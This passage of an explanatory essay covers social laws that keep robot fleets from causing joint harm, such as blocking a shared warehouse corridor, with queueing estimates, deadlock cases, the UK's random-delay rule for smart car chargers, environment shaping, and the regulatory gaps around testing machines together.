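A law can be useful under this definition without protecting the person in the corridor, because the definition only requires that the robots can all reach their goals. The warehouse robots don't interfere with each other's tasks, so even an empty set of constraints counts as useful. The operator has to look for a useful law that also prevents the joint harm.

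Shoham and Tennenholtz show how much the choice of law can matter, using robots on a square grid. Their simplest law makes every robot move constantly along one fixed loop through all the points. Robots never collide, even without sensors, but on a 100 × 100 grid a robot may need almost 10,000 steps to reach the point next to it. A more elaborate law uses one-way lanes, first-come-first-served junctions and special rules for moving inside each block, and it requires robots to sense their immediate neighbours. If the grid is large compared with the number of robots, a trip that would take a lone robot 100 steps takes roughly 300 at most under this law.

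### How hard a useful law is to find

Finding a useful law, or showing that none exists, is NP-complete. A computer can check a proposed law in time polynomial in the number of states, but no known method always finds one that quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

The proof turns a well-known logic puzzle into a search for a law. The puzzle is to make each variable true or false so that every clause in a list is satisfied. One clause might be "x or y or not z". In the search for a law, an agent has to pass through one state for each clause. It can pass the state for the example clause by taking the action "x", for instance, but only if the law forbids the action "not x". A useful law therefore determines which variables are true, which gives a solution to the puzzle.

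Shoham and Tennenholtz also identify easier cases. The problem is easy if the number of possible transitions from each state is limited, the number of focal states is fixed, and the agent can travel between any two focal states by a short plan that always passes through the same states. Even with limited transitions, dropping any of the other conditions makes the problem NP-complete again. The problem is also easy for an agent made up of a few components, such as its location and the position of its arm, when only a few laws affect each component.

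A designer has to find the law only once, before the robots start work, which makes this difficulty less serious. People can also write laws by hand, as Shoham and Tennenholtz did for their grid. Anyone who knows that two large shelves block the corridor can think of a rule to prevent it, so discovering the harm is probably harder than writing the rule.

When several laws would work, the operator may prefer the least restrictive. *Minimal Social Laws* (Fitoussi and Tennenholtz, 1998) studies useful laws that constrain the agents as little as possible, so that an agent can adapt when its abilities or goals change.

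### One large shelf at a time

The obvious rule is to allow only one large shelf in the corridor at a time. If a crossing takes 30 seconds, at most 120 large shelves can cross in an hour. If twenty robots each had to make five such crossings an hour, they would make 100 in total, and the corridor would be in use five sixths of the time.

That is within the limit, but robots that arrive at random moments will sometimes arrive together and have to queue. For random arrivals and a fixed crossing time of 30 seconds, the mean wait in seconds is

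30 × ρ / (2 × (1 − ρ)),

where ρ is the share of time that the corridor is in use. With twenty robots, this gives 25 / (1/3), or 75 seconds.

| Robots | Crossings needed per hour | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 11 seconds |
| 15 | 75 | 25 seconds |
| 20 | 100 | 75 seconds |
| 23 | 115 | 345 seconds |
| 25 | 125 | Over the limit |

Going from 20 robots to 23 more than quadruples the wait. The formula somewhat overstates waits close to the limit, because a robot stuck in the queue isn't starting new trips. But 25 robots cannot average more than 4.8 crossings an hour each, however they queue.

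Without the rule, twenty robots moving independently would block the corridor about 20 per cent of the time. The rule reduces this to zero but adds 75 seconds to each crossing. A timetable could shorten this delay, since robots that arrived exactly 36 seconds apart would never have to wait.

The operator should also limit the rule to large shelves. If two of each robot's five crossings involve a large shelf, twenty robots need 40 restricted crossings an hour and the mean wait is 7.5 seconds. A rule that admitted one robot at a time, whatever it carried, would keep the mean wait at 75 seconds, and it would not make the corridor easier for people to use if small shelves never get in their way.

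#### Deadlock

Shoham and Tennenholtz warn that simple right-of-way rules, such as giving way to a robot coming from the right, quickly lead to deadlocks. If four robots reach a crossroads from four directions at once, each has another on its right, so none moves.

The corridor rule can cause a deadlock too. At 100 crossings an hour and a mean wait of 75 seconds, about two robots are queuing at any moment. If they stand right outside the exit, the robot inside can't get out, and they can't go in until it does. The operator can prevent this by marking waiting places well away from both ends of the corridor.

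With two corridors in a row, a robot in the first may be waiting to enter the second while a robot in the second waits to enter the first. One solution is to make each robot reserve both corridors before it enters either. This wastes some capacity, because the second corridor stands empty while the robot crosses the first.

A robot that breaks down in the corridor also keeps every other robot out. The program that grants entry could cancel the robot's permission after a minute, but the shelf would still be there, and admitting another robot would block the corridor. Somebody has to check that the corridor is clear before another robot enters.

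### Random delays in car chargers

Agents that would otherwise act at the same moment can sometimes avoid joint harm by spreading out their actions over time, without agreeing on who goes first. The United Kingdom requires this of smart chargers for electric cars, which can change when and how fast they charge in response to a signal.

The government department then responsible for business and energy (BEIS) explained the problem in its impact assessment, *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* (2021). If many cars start charging at once, for example because the price of electricity has just dropped, the sudden rise in demand makes it difficult to balance supply and demand. A trial called Electric Nation recorded a surge at 10 p.m. among drivers who had chosen to delay their charging. The surge was larger than the normal peak at the end of the rush hour, but it stayed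 within the substation's limits, probably because other demand was low at that time of night.

NESO, the operator of Great Britain's electricity system, cites forecasts of 12 to 26 million electric vehicles by 2035. If 2 per cent of their chargers switched on together at 7 kilowatts each, demand would jump by 1.7 to 3.6 gigawatts.

*The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* (2021) apply to chargers for private use at homes and workplaces. By default, a charger must wait a random time of up to 600 seconds, chosen to the nearest second, before it starts charging or changes the charging speed. It must also support delays of up to 1,800 seconds and allow the maximum to be changed remotely. The owner can cancel the delay each time. BEIS said it chose ten minutes as the default after people raised concerns about inconvenience to drivers.

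Another part of the same law may make simultaneous switching more likely. It requires chargers to have default charging hours outside peak times, which the law defines as 8 to 11 a.m. and 4 to 10 p.m. on weekdays. If many manufacturers set the default hours to begin when the evening peak ends, their chargers will all be ready to start at 10 p.m., the time of the surge in the trial.

#### What a delay can and cannot do

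Suppose 1,000 chargers of 7 kilowatts each are due to start at 10 p.m. Without a delay, demand jumps by 7 megawatts at once. With random delays of up to ten minutes, it rises by about 0.7 megawatts a minute, which gives the grid more time to respond. But by 10:10 p.m. all the chargers are on, and demand is as high as it would have been without the delays. NESO accepts that random delays soften sudden steps in demand, but warns that demand could still climb by several gigawatts very quickly.

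Delays reduce a peak only if they are long compared with the activity that causes it. A car may charge for hours, so ten minutes makes little difference to how many cars are charging at once. A corridor crossing takes only 30 seconds. If three robots with large shelves all set off when a lorry arrives, and each first waits a random time of up to ten minutes, the chance that none of their crossings overlap is

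(1 − 2 × 30/600)³ = 0.9³ = 0.729.

Without the delays, the robots would certainly block the corridor. With delays of up to ten minutes, the chance is about 27 per cent, and with delays of up to 30 minutes it is about 10 per cent. The robots need no messages, map or central controller. However, under the ten-minute limit each robot waits five minutes on average, and two shelves can still meet. If the robots can communicate with a central program, the one-at-a-time rule is better because the last of the three would wait only 60 seconds and the corridor would stay open.

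#### Evidence from the chargers

The law has been in force since June 2022, but there is little evidence yet of its effect on the grid. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Smart Charging Process Evaluation* (2024) examined how manufacturers and customers had responded by 2023. Manufacturers reported that more than 90 per cent of charger models on the market had the required functions, apart from the security features. The evaluation described the use of the random delay and default charging hours as "immature", and left measuring the law's impact to later studies planned for 2025 and 2027.

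Customers were more likely to ignore the smart functions than to override them. This is bad for savings that depend on people choosing a cheaper tariff, but probably good for the random delay, which works unless they override it.

Researchers also know fairly little about how large the problem is without delays. In *Herding from uncoordinated smart charging of EVs*, Samende, Akshaya and colleagues (2025) note that theoretical warnings are common, but few studies document how often or how much chargers on real networks synchronise.

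### Changing the building

*Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* proposes changing the surroundings instead of the agent. This is useful when the agent's model lacks the details needed to learn about the harm, or when harm is unavoidable, as with a box-pushing robot in a fully carpeted room.

The method involves an actor, which is the agent doing the task, and a designer, who is usually the person using it. They share a map of the surroundings and work in a loop:

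1. The actor plans its best route and gives the designer a few sample trips.
2. The designer estimates the side effects of those trips. If they exceed the designer's tolerance, the designer picks the change that reduces them most after subtracting its cost.
3. The actor plans again with the changed map. If it can no longer finish its task within its slack, the designer rejects the change and tries another.

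The loop ends when the harm is low enough, when the designer has tried every change, or when none is worth its cost.

Some changes to the space don't affect the agent's behaviour. For example, a robot that doesn't represent rugs will take the same route after somebody covers one with a protective sheet. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein prove that this holds whenever a change affects only features that the agent's policy ignores. The agent then doesn't need a new plan, and its task performance cannot suffer.

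#### Experiments and a survey

In a simulated room of 15 × 15 squares, the designer could choose among 24 changes, such as removing the rug, covering it or moving a vase. The designer needed at most five sample trips to find a change that avoided the side effects without altering the robot's route. Trying three sufficiently different changes worked about as well as trying all 24.

The researchers compared environment shaping with a robot that received feedback on 500 actions and avoided only the ones a person had disapproved of. That robot caused about as much harm as before, because it often replaced a disapproved action with another that was just as bad. It did better when it learned to predict which other actions were harmful, but environment shaping still worked better.

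A separate survey asked people whether they would be willing to make such changes, and received 180 valid responses about a household robot and 180 about a self-driving car. About 74 per cent were willing to put down a protective sheet for the robot, and about 93 per cent were willing to install a pothole sensor in the car. Of those willing, 64 per cent said they would pay 10 dollars for the sheet and 62 per cent said they would pay 50 dollars for the sensor, which is roughly half of all respondents in each case. Fewer people might actually spend the money than said they would.

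#### Changes for several agents

Another experiment simulated 10 to 300 cars on roads with potholes. Shaping reduced total harm substantially as the number of cars grew. Feedback sometimes did about as well with few cars, but a person had to supervise each car separately. For 300 cars, choosing a change took about 750 seconds, or about 490 if the designer tried only half the options.

The simulation assumed that all the cars had the same abilities and that changes to the road would not create new coordination problems. The method adds up the harm each car causes individually, so a designer using it for the corridor would instead have to score each change by how much it reduces the average joint penalty. The sample trips would also need to show all the robots at the same time.

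How much a change helps depends on the size of the fleet. Suppose a wider corridor lets a person get past two large shelves but not three, and each robot has a large shelf there a tenth of the time. With three robots, widening the corridor cuts the time it is blocked from 2.8 per cent to 0.1 per cent. With twenty robots, the time falls only from 61 per cent to 32 per cent. A separate walkway for people would work for any number of robots, and would leave their routes unchanged as long as it took no space from them.

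Widening the corridor may change the robots' routes. If robots can drive faster in a wider corridor, some that used to take the detour will switch to the corridor, and the extra traffic could cancel part of the benefit. The designer should therefore let every robot replan before measuring the penalty.

### Robots from several makers

If three companies each run robots in the same warehouse, they need a shared way to apply a traffic rule. VDA 5050, a standard interface developed by German industry associations, lets one control program direct vehicles from different makers. The program sends each vehicle a route as a list of points and connecting segments, but can release the route one part at a time. A vehicle waits at the end of the released part until it receives more. The program could therefore enforce the corridor rule by releasing the corridor to only one large shelf at a time.

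Open-RMF, an open-source system, leaves more of the planning to each fleet. Software called an adapter connects each fleet to a shared schedule and submits its robots' planned routes. If two routes conflict, the adapters negotiate a change. Routes conflict only if the robots would get in each other's way. If two robots carrying shelves could pass each other but would leave no room for a person, the system would not treat that as a conflict unless the operator added a rule about people.

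Both approaches depend on every company's robots taking part, but a physical barrier does not. For example, a gate that admits one large shelf at a time would hold back any company's robot, provided the robot can detect a closed gate.

#### The gain from breaking a rule

Shoham and Tennenholtz assume that all agents obey the law and leave open how much damage disobedient agents could do. Tennenholtz (1998) adds that when agents have different designers, some laws may be irrational to follow.

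Each company has a reason to break the corridor rule. With twenty robots, one robot that enters without permission saves about 75 seconds per crossing. The other nineteen make 95 crossings an hour and occupy the corridor 79 per cent of the time, so the disobedient robot blocks people on about four of the five crossings it makes each hour.

### Who observes the harm and who pays

Each company's records show only its own shelves, so every company can truthfully report that it never had more than one shelf in the corridor. Somebody has to combine the records and match their times to find the harm. Companies may refuse to share them, for example because their routes reveal their customers. A side-effect monitor that relies on data from all the robots would then lack some of that data.

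The building's operator can avoid this problem by observing the corridor directly. A camera at each end could count large shelves and waiting people without any company's data. The operator can also make access to the building conditional on obeying the traffic rules. This works well in a warehouse because one party controls the space. Software agents from different companies that meet on the open internet may have no equivalent operator.

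Even companies that know about the harm may leave it to others to act. Suppose ten companies share the warehouse, and a separate walkway would cost 10,000 dollars and save each of them 2,000 dollars in compensation. Together they would save 20,000 dollars. But a company that paid for the walkway alone would lose 8,000 dollars, whereas it would gain 2,000 dollars if the others paid. If companies don't compensate people who have to wait, they would save nothing and have even less reason to pay.

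Charging companies for the harm doesn't entirely solve this. If two companies' robots block the corridor together and each company pays half the penalty, each would prefer the other's robot to take the detour, so the companies still need a rule about whose turn it is.

BEIS gives a similar argument for regulating chargers. Smart charging saves money for everyone on the grid, but buyers mainly consider their own savings, so too few would choose it. BEIS also describes protection against cyberattacks on the grid as a public good, because everyone benefits from it and no company would find it profitable to provide enough.

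### Whether the law requires joint tests

The charger regulations deal with a joint harm by setting a requirement for each charger. The Office for Product Safety and Standards' *A Study on Developing Options for Assessing Compliance* (2025) explains that the seller must make sure a charger complies when it is sold. The regulations don't require anyone to show what happens when a thousand chargers receive the same signal.

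This makes the law fairly easy to apply to competing companies, since none of them needs the others' cooperation. But testing chargers one at a time can miss a fault that matters only in a group. Computers usually produce "random" numbers by a fixed calculation from a starting value. If every charger of one model used the same starting value after a power cut, each charger's delays would look random, but the chargers would all switch on together. An inspector would have to test at least two side by side to notice.

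The European Union's AI Act comes somewhat closer to covering systems together, since it requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors that arise from their interaction with people or other systems. However, this duty applies to each system's provider, and the corridor robots make no errors in their own tasks. A maker could meet the requirement without running its robots alongside another company's.

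EU machinery law treats several machines as one if they are arranged and controlled to work as a whole towards the same end, as on a production line. The combined machine then has to meet the safety requirements. Robots that belong to different companies and make separate deliveries probably don't qualify, because each has its own end. A building operator who wants the robots tested together would therefore do best to require this in its contracts with their owners.
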